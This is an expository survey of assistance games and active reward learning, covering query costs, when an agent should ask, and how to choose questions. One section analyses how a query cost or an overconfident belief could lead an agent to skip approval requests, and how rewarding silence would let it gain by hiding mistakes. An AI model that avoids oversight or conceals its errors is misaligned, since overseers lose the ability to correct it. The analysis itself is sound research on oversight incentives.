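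Suppose θ is 0.52. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would learn from this only that θ is above 0.5, so it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each item instead, their work is worth only 1.00. But a robot that expects people to choose the best mix will infer that the two items are equally valuable and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 to make the robot's work worth 3.2 more. Answering a question is the same kind of trade, since the person loses a little time so that the agent can do better later.

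### Turning the game into a decision problem for one agent

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier model that leaves out the person's incentive to teach. The person picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and takes turns with an assistant that can see everything except the goal. The person follows a fixed policy, which needn't be a good one. The assistant's actions can have different costs, and they normally include doing nothing. All rewards reflect the person's point of view. In a shorter 2007 version, Fern and colleagues said the assistant's objective was to minimize overall cost.

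Once the person's policy is fixed, only the agent has decisions left to make. Its problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a Markov decision process in which the agent cannot see the whole state. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing this for assistance games in general. The conversion treats θ as a hidden part of the state that never changes. The person's behaviour becomes part of how the world works, and each of their actions is a clue about θ. If *b*(θ) is the probability the agent gives to θ, then after it sees the person take action *a*<sup>H</sup> in state *s*, its new probability is

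$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

In the A-or-B example, the agent gives A a probability of 0.7. If 90% of the person's answers are right and the answer is "B", the weights become 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for A and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for B, so the probability of A falls to about 0.21. The same formula applies to actions other than answers. A person who takes eggs and flour from the cupboard gives the agent evidence about what they want to cook, without the agent having to interrupt them.

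Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the full game, in which the person's policy is not fixed, also reduces to a POMDP. Each hidden state pairs a world state with a value of θ, and the best policies depend only on the current state and the agent's beliefs. This reduction makes the set of actions much larger. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that each action in the new problem combines a move for the agent with a rule that gives the person's move for every possible θ. With four moves for the person and ten values of θ, there are 4<sup>10</sup> such rules, or about a million.

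The problem is hard even when the person follows a fixed policy. Fern and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-complete even if every action has a predictable effect on the world. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Their proof uses a person whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, so everyday cases may be easier. The fixed policy also has to resemble how the real person behaves. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate could do badly with them.

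Preferences can also change. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study players who repeat the game over many rounds while θ may vary between rounds. They measure assistance regret, the gap between the players' total reward and what the best pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. Their learning algorithms are the first proven to run efficiently for the repeated game.

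### Adding the cost of interaction

The general definition leaves room for human burden but doesn't require it. A designer can include it by splitting the reward in two:

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) = R_{\text{task}}(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) - C(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

Here *C* is the interaction cost. In the simplest version, it equals *c* when the agent asks a question and 0 otherwise. *C* can also depend on the state, so that it is higher for a question during a meeting, or on the person's action, so that it is higher for a long explanation than for a nod. If *C* depends on θ, the agent can be unsure how much a particular person minds questions and learn this from their reactions.

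In Krueger and colleagues' active reinforcement learning, the agent bears the cost *c* of each query. In an assistance game, the person bears the cost, and the agent loses the same amount because the two share a reward. This holds only for costs that the designer includes in *R*. If *R* covers only the task, the agent will ignore the cost of the person's time.

### Asking in the middle of a task

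*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares assistance with reward learning. Rohin Shah, the lead author, explained on the podcast TalkRL that a reward-learning system has two separate parts. One interacts with the person to estimate the reward function, possibly as a probability distribution over several candidates. The other acts to maximize expected reward under that estimate. An assistance agent does both jobs with a single policy, so it can plan questions along with its other actions.

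Active reward learning is a special case of assistance in which the person and the agent only communicate at first, and then the agent acts and can't ask anything more. Assistance in general also allows plans that don't fit this two-phase structure.

Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her which filling she wants and finish the pie. The plan depends on an answer the robot doesn't have yet but expects to get.

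Suppose the right pie is worth 10, a wrong one is worth 0, and each of the three fillings is equally likely to be the right one. The robot could phone Alice at work, but the interruption would subtract 5, while asking her at home would subtract only 1. Guessing is then worth 3.3 on average, phoning is worth 5, and making the crust first and asking at home is worth 9. Delay doesn't make the answer less valuable here, as it did in the bandit problems, because the robot has useful work to do that doesn't depend on the answer.

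A robot with a single policy for asking and acting can also judge which questions will matter. Shah describes a household robot that tries to learn its owner's whole reward function. It asks when they like to eat dinner, what colour they would paint the house, and where they would hide if aliens came from Mars. Every answer would tell it something about the reward function. A robot that also plans its own actions can see that the answer about aliens is unlikely ever to affect what it does, and can put off asking until it needs to know.

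Sometimes the agent doesn't need to ask. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, the robot can immediately fetch the mixing bowl and egg beater. A reward-learning system couldn't use what it saw until the next time she baked. Shah and colleagues also considered a compromise in which a learning part and an acting part take turns, with perhaps ten steps each. Shah said that this doesn't work. The two parts still plan separately, so the learning part can't choose its questions based on which answers the acting part will need.

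Postponing a question can also give the person time to find out the answer. Assistance games normally assume that the person knows θ from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) instead studies a robot that helps someone who is still discovering what they like by trying different options. Asking such a person early would take up their time without getting a reliable answer.

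Shah compares ideal agents and leaves open how to build one. Keeping a probability for every reward function Alice might have, and updating them all whenever she acts, takes far too much computation. The comparison is also about how a system behaves, not how developers train it. Shah notes that developers could use ordinary human feedback to train a system that then acts like an assistant.

### When a mistake is serious and when it is easy to fix

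In the original A-or-B example, the agent earned 10 for the right action and lost 10 for the wrong one, and asking was worthwhile if it reduced the reward by less than 6. Doing nothing earned 0, which was worse than acting on a guess, so the agent had no reason to wait.

Suppose now that a wrong action loses 40. Acting on the best guess is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so the agent would rather wait. A true answer still leads to a reward of 10 − *c*, so the agent should ask if *c* is below 10 and wait if it is higher. Without the option to wait, it would ask for any *c* up to 15, because its only alternative would be to act on its best guess, with an expected loss of 5.

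Suppose instead that the person can correct a wrong action at a cost of 2, which covers their effort and the repair. A wrong guess then leaves the agent with 8. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, so asking is better only if *c* is below 0.6. This limit is the 0.3 chance of a mistake multiplied by the correction cost of 2.

| Result of a wrong action | Expected reward from acting now | Highest price worth paying for a true answer | What the agent does at a higher price |
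|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 10 | 4 | 6 | Acts on its guess |
| Loses 40 | −5 | 10 | Waits |
| Person corrects it for 2 | 9.4 | 0.6 | Acts on its guess |

When the cost of asking, *c*, is 12, the agent acts without asking in two of the three cases and does nothing in the other. When *c* is 3, it asks in the first two cases and acts without asking in the third. A designer who raises *c* to stop an agent from asking people too many questions can't tell from *c* alone whether the agent will act without asking or do nothing instead.

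Fern and colleagues also study a restricted model in which wrong guesses carry no penalty. The assistant offers to help with whatever it thinks the person will do next, and the person ignores any offer that doesn't suit them. A simple policy that looks only one step ahead has an expected regret no higher than the entropy of the goal distribution. With 1,000 equally likely goals, the assistant would miss, on average, at most about ten more chances to help than one that knew the goal from the start. Because the assistant can learn by offering help, it has little need to ask questions.

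The limit of 0.6 assumes that the person always notices the mistake. If they notice only half the time, and the loss of 10 remains when they don't, a wrong action is worth −1 on average and the limit rises to 3.3. An agent whose mistakes are easy to undo but hard to spot should therefore ask far more often than it would if the person noticed every mistake.

Waiting can also lose value. If a delay loses 6, perhaps because a patient's condition is getting worse, the agent does better by acting than by waiting, because acting has an expected value of −5 even with a possible loss of 40. The agent should now ask if asking loses no more than 15, and otherwise act without asking.

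Waiting is worth more when asking will cost less later. Suppose that an answer is worth 10, that asking costs 3 now and 1 this evening, and that the delay loses 1. Asking now is then worth 7, and asking this evening is worth 8. While it waits, the agent should avoid actions that would make the answer useless. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an extreme case, in which the agent learns nothing more about the true reward until a certain time and then learns all of it. Until then, the best policy balances expected reward against the agent's ability to pursue whichever reward function turns out to be the true one.

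### Asking which side effects are acceptable

An agent may know what a person wants done but not what it is allowed to disturb while doing it. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes involve opening a door or moving boxes that may contain something fragile. The person hasn't said which of these changes they would mind, and asking about every object would be "unbearably tedious".

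Zhang and colleagues sort the features of the environment into those the robot knows it may change, those it knows it must not change, and those it isn't sure it may change. The robot treats the uncertain features as forbidden until the person says otherwise, and looks for the best plan within those limits.

To find out which features are worth asking about, the robot first plans as if it could change all the unknown ones. Its best route crosses the carpet, so it adds the carpet to a list. It then plans again with the carpet forbidden. On the new route it would open a door and move a box, so it adds those too. The robot continues, forbidding different combinations of listed features, until no new ones appear. It ends up with the carpet, one door and two boxes. A third box and another door never appear in a best plan, so the robot has no reason to ask about them. It can also skip 11 of the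 16 combinations because it already has the best plan for them.

The robot may interrupt the person only once and ask about at most *k* features. It chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much better it could have done with a different question of the same size. Suppose a slow route that changes nothing is worth 0 and the carpet route is worth 10. Going through the door and around the boxes is worth 5. That rises to 8 if the robot may also move the first box, or 7 if it may move the second.

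If *k* is 2, the best pair for the robot to ask about is the carpet and the door, because that pair has the lowest worst-case regret, 3. The worst case is that the carpet is forbidden but the door and the first box are fine. The robot then gets 5, when asking about the door and the box would have led to 8. If it asks about the door and the first box, the worst case is that only the carpet is fine, and it gets 0 when it could have had 10. If it asks about the carpet and the first box, its regret could be 8, because permission to move the box is useless without permission to open the door.

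Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm on 1,500 simulated grids, each with ten randomly placed carpets. It always found a question with the smallest possible maximum regret, and as *k* grew it needed much less computation than checking every combination. A simpler method, which builds up the question greedily, often did as well when *k* was small, but its questions were clearly worse when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features. When *k* was close to the total number of unknown features, even random questions worked well, because there was little left to choose.

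Another experiment used doors that the robot could close behind it. The greedy method used both parts of its question on the same door, asking whether the robot was allowed to open it and whether it had to close it afterwards. The new algorithm asked about the door and the carpet. Closing a door takes only one extra step, so permission to leave it open is worth little, just as a question is worth little in the A-or-B example when a correction costs only 2.

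The method uses the limit *k* instead of a query cost, so it picks the best question without checking whether that question is worth the interruption. It also assumes that the robot already has a safe plan and is looking for a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where the robot has no safe plan. The robot tries to ask about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

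### Does a query cost discourage oversight?

Each question has a query cost *c*, so if two plans do equally well at the task, the agent will choose the one that asks the person fewer questions. Some questions are requests for approval, so the query cost may give the agent a reason to avoid human oversight, which is people's ability to check what it is doing and stop it.

One reply is that the value of asking rises with the stakes while the cost of asking stays the same. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the person wants A, and *c* is 2. If a wrong action loses 40, a question is worth only 0.5, so the agent acts. If a wrong action loses 1,000, acting has an expected reward of −0.1, so the agent would rather wait than act. A true answer is then worth the full 10, so the agent asks. An agent that reasons correctly will therefore save its questions for the decisions where an answer is worth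 the most.

The reply fails if the agent is more confident than it should be. Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.99 when 0.7 is justified, and a wrong action loses 40. At *c* = 2 it acts, expecting 9.5, but the true expected reward is −5. Asking would have earned 8. A lower query cost reduces the harm from overconfidence because the agent keeps asking at higher levels of confidence. It stops asking once it is more than 96% sure at *c* = 2, and once it is more than 99% sure at *c* = 0.5. But if it is completely sure, it expects no benefit from asking even when *c* is zero.

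People may also be unable to correct an overconfident agent through their ordinary behaviour. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) analyse a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. Two blocks are already in place, and each player adds one more. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top. The robot assumes that the person simply places a block wherever it fits the shape they want.

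A person who wants the first shape has to place a block at the side. A person who wants the second could do the same, but would do so only half the time because the top is equally good. If *b* is the robot's initial probability for the first shape, seeing a block at the side raises it to

$$b' = \frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If *b* is 0.25, *b*′ is only 0.4, so the robot still puts its block on top and completes the second shape. If the person places a block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side, which also completes the second shape. Whenever the robot starts with more than two-thirds of its belief on the wrong shape, nothing the person builds can stop the robot from completing that shape. The game has no questions or query cost, so the failure comes entirely from the robot's beliefs and its model of the person.

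Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that a different model of the person fixes the problem. If the robot assumes that the person chooses moves partly to inform it, a block at the side signals the first shape and a block on top the second, so one move is enough whatever the robot believed before. Their proof covers games in which the person can signal every goal this way without losing any reward, and they checked it only on the block-building example. They acknowledge a concern in earlier work that robots of this kind may be more sensitive to errors in their model of the person, but argue that such a robot still responds more readily to people's actions.

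An agent that underestimates the harm of a wrong action asks too rarely, just as an overconfident one does. If a wrong action loses 40 but the agent thinks it loses 10, it won't ask when the query cost *c* is above 6. At *c* = 8 it acts, with a true expected reward of −5, when asking would have earned 2. Mistaking permanent harm for something the person can fix is worse. An agent that expects a correction to reduce its reward by only 2 will act without asking even at *c* = 1, and will get −5 on average instead of 9.

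In an assistance game, an agent doesn't benefit from hiding its mistakes, even when each correction lowers its reward by 2. The reward depends on what the person wants, not on whether they complain, so a corrected mistake leaves the agent with 8 and a hidden one leaves it with −10. Laidlaw and colleagues give this as a general advantage of assistance games over training on human approval, where an agent can gain by misleading the people who judge it. But the advantage depends on a reward function that counts the harm of a hidden mistake. If a designer penalizes the agent for every correction and counts silence as success, the agent gains by hiding mistakes.

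A designer can also exclude some decisions from the calculation. Zhang and colleagues' robot leaves an unknown feature alone, no matter how sure it is that the person wouldn't mind or how high the query cost is. Their approximations may lead it to ask poor questions, but they don't allow it to change unknown features. A high query cost can therefore make this robot slower or less useful, but can't lead it to cross the carpet on a guess. This protection covers only the features in the robot's model. If the model omits the risk that a cat will escape through an open door, the robot has no reason to ask about it.

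## Theory: which question to ask and when to stop

The agent in the A-or-B example had only one question to consider. A robot that learns from comparisons can show a person any two of its possible movements, so it may have hundreds of thousands of questions to choose from, and most would teach it very little.

Research on this choice usually starts from a simple reward model. The robot describes each movement, or trajectory, ξ by a list of features Φ(ξ), such as its average speed and its distance from obstacles. The reward is a weighted sum of these features:

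$$R(\xi) = \omega \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

The robot has to learn the weights ω, which describe how much the person cares about each feature. It keeps a probability for every possible ω and updates these probabilities after each answer. Planning the best sequence of questions takes too much computation, so most methods are greedy, which means they score each question as if it were the last.

### Volume removal

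Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, scored questions by the "volume" they remove from the set of possible weights. After an answer, the robot multiplies the probability of each ω by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer. The results add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed. If *P*(*q* | *Q*) is the probability the robot gives to answer *q* before it asks question *Q*, the expected volume removed is

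$$1 - \sum_{q} P(q \mid Q)^2$$

In simulated driving, this method learned faster than approaches that didn't choose their questions actively or didn't construct new ones.

With two options, the score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the robot considers both answers equally likely. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that two identical options always reach this maximum. The person can only pick at random, so each answer has a 50% chance whatever the weights ω are. Either answer halves the probability of every ω, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 restores their original values. The robot therefore learns nothing, even though it has removed half the volume. The same holds for any number *K* of identical options, which reach the highest possible score of 1 − 1/*K*.

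Volume removal can still work in practice because the search for the best question usually gets stuck before it finds an identical pair. But the search may end on a pair that is almost identical. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a household robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 m/s is equally likely to be right. The robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s. This splits the range exactly in half, but a person can't see the difference.

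### Information gain and easy questions

Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing questions by information gain instead. They wrote it as

$$I(\omega; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[H(q \mid \omega, Q)\right]$$

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. *H*(*q* | *Q*) is the robot's uncertainty about which answer it will get. The amount subtracted is the person's own uncertainty when answering, averaged over the weights the person might have. A question scores highly if the robot can't predict the answer but the person can give it with confidence.

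Suppose the reward falls by 1 for every metre per second between the robot's speed and the speed the person wants, and people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model. Someone who wants 8 m/s picks 5.1 over 4.9 only 55% of the time, because the rewards differ by just 0.2. The same person picks 7.5 over 2.5 more than 99% of the time.

| Question | Expected volume removed | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
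|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical speeds | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.9 or 5.1 m/s | 0.5 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 2.5 or 7.5 m/s | 0.5 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| A question whose answer the robot already knows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Volume removal gives the same score to all three choices of speed, but the choice between 2.5 and 7.5 m/s supplies about a hundred times as much information as the choice between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s. The wider choice doesn't supply a full bit because someone who wants about 5 m/s would still find it hard to choose. A robot that chooses questions by information gain doesn't need a separate rule favouring easy ones, because an answer close to a coin flip carries little information. Information gain also takes no more computation than volume removal.

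The person's uncertainty in this formula measures how consistently they answer, not how much effort they make. If people have to watch two long clips several times but then always choose the same one, the question counts as easy.

The preference for easy questions also depends on how people are assumed to make mistakes. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) uses a model in which the chance of a mistake depends on which option is truly better, but not on how close the options are. If 90% of answers are right under this model, the choice between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s supplies 0.53 bits, as much as the choice between 2.5 and 7.5 m/s. A robot that wrongly assumes this kind of error has no reason to avoid asking people to compare options they can't tell apart.

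### Simulations and a user study

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods in four simulated environments. One was an abstract linear system. In the others, a car drove near another vehicle, a robot tossed a capsule-shaped object into baskets, and a robot arm called Fetch reached for a goal among obstacles. In each environment, the researchers simulated 100 users with random weights, and the robot chose its questions from 500,000 candidate pairs. They measured learning by how closely the robot's estimated weights matched the true weights in direction.

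Learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four environments. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers to information gain's questions, especially early on, when mistakes slow learning the most. They gave only slightly fewer wrong answers to these questions than to random ones, which suggests that the difference is due more to volume removal's questions being unusually hard than to information gain's being unusually easy.

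In some runs, the simulated users could also answer "About Equal". With identical options, they would choose this answer 46% of the time and each option 27% of the time. Because the three answers aren't equally likely, an identical pair scores 0.64 for volume removal, slightly below the maximum of 0.67. The extra answer improved volume removal considerably, but learning was still faster with information gain.

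The researchers then tested both methods with people. Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 answered questions about a physical Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features, described in plain language, to encourage them to answer consistently. They answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had chosen each one. After every question, they rated how easy it was to choose on a 7-point scale and reported whether they could tell the options apart.

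| Measure | Driving simulation | Tossing simulation | Physical Fetch robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Easier questions | Information gain (*p* < 0.005) | Information gain (*p* < 0.005) | Information gain (*p* < 0.005) |
| Fewer pairs that people couldn't tell apart | Information gain (*p* < 0.05) | Information gain (*p* < 0.005) | No significant difference |
| Preferred final behaviour | Information gain (*p* < 0.05) | Information gain (*p* < 0.05) | Not tested |

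For the last comparison, each person saw one trajectory per method, optimized for the reward function that method had learned. The researchers left out Fetch because optimizing its trajectories took too much computation. They couldn't plot learning speed for real people, as they had for simulated ones, because nobody knows a real person's true weights. But each method had asked 15 questions, so people's final preference suggests that the method they preferred produced better behaviour from the same number of answers. The study didn't include random questions, so it can't show whether people would find those harder than questions chosen by information gain.

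*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes a separate study with 15 people in which the robot needed about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several participants complained about the wait. For 15 questions, the wait adds up to more than 11 minutes, which counting only answering time would leave out. The robot in that study used volume removal, but information gain needs about as much computation.

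The same paper points to a side effect that Habibian and colleagues identified in 2021. A robot that asks easy questions may lead people to think it has learned less than it has.

### A price on information

Bıyık and colleagues added a query cost by subtracting it from the information gain. The robot looks for the question with the highest net value:

$$\max_{Q}\; \left[\, I(\omega; q \mid Q) - c(Q) \,\right]$$

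The cost *c*(*Q*) can depend on how long the question takes to answer, how many similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the options are to interpret. Because information gain is measured in bits, the cost has to be too. A designer who sets *c* to 0.1 treats the person's effort on one question as worth a tenth of a bit.

Their stopping theorem states that the robot should stop asking if and only if the best available question has a negative net value. Later answers can partly repeat what earlier ones revealed, so a series of questions supplies at most as much information as its questions would supply separately. No question in the series has a higher net value than the best one available now, so if that value is negative, the whole series has a negative net value too. For example, if every question costs 0.1 bits and the best one supplies 0.08, asking that question loses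 0.02 bits and asking any five questions loses at least 0.10.

The theorem assumes that people answer as the model predicts, that each answer depends only on the question and the person's weights, and that the robot's search finds the best question. It also assumes that questions won't become less of a burden, as they might once the person is less busy. Growing annoyance doesn't cause this problem, because it makes later questions even less worthwhile.

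There is also a gap between the proof and the way these robots work. The proof covers lists of questions fixed in advance, but a robot can choose its second question after hearing the first answer. Suppose a person wants a cleaning robot to work in either the kitchen or the bathroom, and wants either a quick clean or a deep one. All four combinations are equally likely. The robot can ask three questions, each at a cost of 0.85 bits:

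- "Which room?", which people answer correctly 97% of the time, supplies 0.81 bits.
- "Do you want a deep clean of the kitchen?" also supplies 0.81 bits, if everyone answers truthfully and people who want the bathroom cleaned say no.
- The same question about the bathroom supplies 0.81 bits too.

None of these questions is worth its cost, so under the rule the robot asks nothing. But if the robot first learns which room the person means, the question about a deep clean of that room supplies almost a full bit. Together the two answers supply about 1.8 bits at a cost of 1.7, so asking both questions is worthwhile. The robot misses this because it looks only one question ahead, just as a bandit agent stops too early when it looks only one observation ahead.

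Bıyık and colleagues tested the stopping rule in the same four environments. They gave a lower cost to questions whose options differed mainly in one feature, since people may find them easier to interpret. To set the overall level of the cost, they simulated 100 users and found the cost that would have made the robot stop when its learning levelled off. They then applied the average of these costs to 100 new simulated users. In every environment, the robot stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. Giving every question the same cost produced similar results.

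This shows that one setting can work for many simulated users. But the researchers derived the cost from the robot's learning curve, not from anyone's time or effort, so the test can't show that a real person would want the robot to stop at that point.

### When an informative question is useless

The stopping theorem assigns a value to information whether or not it improves a decision. In the A-or-B example, a true answer supplied 0.88 bits of information and raised the expected reward from 4 to 10.

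Suppose the agent can also ask whether the person likes blue or green paint, although the task involves no painting. If both colours are equally likely, a true answer supplies one bit but has zero value of information. An agent that maximizes information gain asks about the paint first. If each question costs 0.9 bits, it then stops, because the question about A or B supplies only 0.88. It does A as a guess and still expects only 4. An agent that uses the value of information never asks about paint, so it can still ask about A or B.

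In reward learning, it is often not obvious which information is irrelevant. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that an agent trying to learn a reward function precisely may ask about situations it already knows to avoid. The extra precision can't change what the agent does, so it is useful only when researchers want the reward function for its own sake, for example to understand animal behaviour.

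*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) shows that an agent can waste many questions by trying to find the exact description of what a person wants. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely descriptions. The same action is best under the first 999, and a different action is best under the last. Each question checks whether one description is true. The agent needs to ask only about the last description, but a method that tries to find the exact one gives all 1,000 questions the same score and may ask about 500 of them on average before it finishes.

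Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, address this by letting the designer define when two reward functions are similar enough to count as equivalent, for instance when they rank trajectories in the same order. The robot then asks the question that it expects will leave the remaining plausible reward functions most similar by that standard. Once they all count as equivalent, more questions don't help, even if the robot is still unsure of the exact weights.

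Information gain is the special case in which the standard is the probability of the weights themselves. In tests with a synthetic environment, a simulated assistive robot and a language task, the new method did up to 85% better than information gain at learning rewards that worked in a new setting.

Calculating how an answer would actually affect decisions is often harder than calculating information gain, which needs only the predicted answers. Ellis and colleagues point out that an earlier method based on regret has to find the best trajectory for any reward function the robot might consider. Information gain can also be a reasonable choice when the designer doesn't know which tasks the robot will face later, since almost any fact about the person's preferences might matter.

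In numerical tests, Pallone and colleagues found that choosing questions by information gain did about as well as choosing them to reduce wrong predictions of what a person would prefer, and took far less computation. With neural-network reward models, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that information gain was the best of three selection rules overall, followed by disagreement between models, which Christiano and colleagues used, and then entropy. Entropy measures only how unsure the model is about the answer. It doesn't account for the person's own uncertainty, so a question can score highly because it is hard for the person to answer, even if the answer would be uninformative.

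### How many questions are enough

Bıyık and colleagues originally gave a guarantee for greedy questioning. A robot that asks log(1/ε) times as many questions as the best possible sequence should gain at least 1 − ε times as much information, so it would need about three times as many questions to get 95% of the information.

Bıyık and colleagues (2020) acknowledged that information gain lacks the property needed for such a guarantee. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) explains that if a robot chooses all its questions before hearing any answers, greedy selection gains at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of the information that the best set of the same size would. If the robot adapts its questions to the answers, greedy selection may not come within any fixed fraction of the best plan.

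The missing property is adaptive submodularity, which means that the expected benefit of a question never rises as answers come in. The cleaning robot's questions lack it, because asking about a deep clean of the kitchen becomes more useful once the robot knows that the person means the kitchen.

Pallone and colleagues proved that greedy questioning reduces uncertainty as fast as any plan can if the chance of a wrong answer doesn't depend on how close the options are and the agent can construct any options it likes. If each question offers two options and 90% of answers are right, a question removes at most 0.53 bits of uncertainty on average. The agent therefore needs at least 19 questions to remove 10 bits, which is roughly enough to identify one of 1,000 equally likely possibilities.

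Golovin and colleagues instead changed the score so that it does have the missing property. Their algorithm, EC², groups the possible descriptions of what a person wants by the decision they call for. It draws a link between every two descriptions in different groups, and favours questions that are likely to rule out at least one end of many links. In the example with 1,000 descriptions, it immediately asks about the only one that matters. Its expected total cost is at most

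$$2\ln\frac{1}{p_{\min}} + 1$$

times that of the best plan, where *p*<sub>min</sub> is the probability of the least likely description. With 1,000 equally likely descriptions, this limit is about 15 times the best possible cost. To allow for wrong answers, the algorithm treats each pattern of mistakes as a separate description, which makes *p*<sub>min</sub> smaller and the guarantee weaker.

Golovin and colleagues also showed that choosing questions one at a time by their value of information can work very badly, which supports Boutilier's objection to looking only one question ahead.

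Other bounds limit the number of questions directly. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, study an agent that first explores its environment without any information about rewards. It then asks a person to label selected actions as good or bad. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the number of labels it needs is at most

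$$\frac{H \times \dim^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here *H* is the number of steps in the task, and dim measures how complicated the reward function could be. For a weighted sum of features, dim is roughly proportional to the number of features. The margin Δ is how far the person's accuracy stays above 50%, so it is 0.3 for someone who is right at least 80% of the time. Doubling the number of features means up to four times as many questions. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the limit rises ninefold.

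The limit on the number of questions doesn't depend on how close to perfect the agent's final behaviour has to be. Every action is either good or bad, and the person is always more likely to give the right label than the wrong one. After enough questions, the agent very probably has the right label for every action it explored, so more answers can't help. A stricter target requires more exploration, which doesn't take up the person's time.

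The agent picks actions on which two models of the person's answers could disagree most while still agreeing closely on the actions it has already picked. It can choose all its questions before seeing any answers, so the person can answer them in one sitting. This avoids the burden of keeping someone on call, which Krueger and colleagues warned about.

The formula shows how the number of questions grows, but a designer can't use it to decide how many questions to allow. With ten steps, ten features and a person who is right 80% of the time, it gives about 11,000 questions, ignoring constant factors. In a small simulation by Kong and Yang, the agent needed about 70 questions to get within 0.02 of the best policy, compared with about 200 for an agent that didn't choose its questions.

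Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, prove a similar limit for comparisons. In each round, their agent receives a prompt, picks two responses, and asks which is better only if it is unsure enough of the answer. With *d* features, the number of questions is at most about

$$\frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

again apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Here Δ has a different meaning. It is the smallest difference in reward between the best response and any worse one, across all prompts. The limit doesn't grow with the number of rounds, so an agent that handles a million prompts needs no more answers than one that handles a hundred thousand.

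The agent has to know Δ in advance to set its threshold for asking. If Δ is unknown, Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values. They also built a practical version for language models that used about half the usual number of labels, but their proof doesn't cover that version.

This result is weaker when two responses have nearly equal rewards. If the smallest difference in reward is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the limit on questions rises a hundredfold, even if the difference affects only one rare prompt and choosing the worse response would do almost no harm. Ji and colleagues count questions separately from lost reward, so their method has no way to trade off the extra questions against that small loss. An agent with a query cost could accept the loss and stop asking.

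## Experiments: how many questions good selection saves

Theory can bound how fast the number of questions grows, but only experiments can show how many questions good selection saves in practice. The fairest test compares two copies of the same system, one that chooses its questions and one that asks at random. Many of the best-known figures come from other comparisons, so they also include savings from changes in how the system trains.

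### Robots and video games

Christiano and colleagues trained three copies of their reward model on different random samples of the answers. Their system then drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those on which the copies' predictions varied most. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) gives the disagreement as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of copies that favour one clip. With three copies, this score is 0 if they all agree and 2/9 if one differs, so it can't rank the pairs on which the copies disagree.

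On eight simulated robotics tasks, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with 700 answers and slightly outperformed it with 1,400 simulated answers. On seven Atari games, it matched ordinary reinforcement learning on only some, even with 5,500 answers from people.

Selection explains little of these results, since on some tasks it did worse than random questions with the same number of simulated answers. The timing of the questions had a clearer effect. When the system asked all its questions at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

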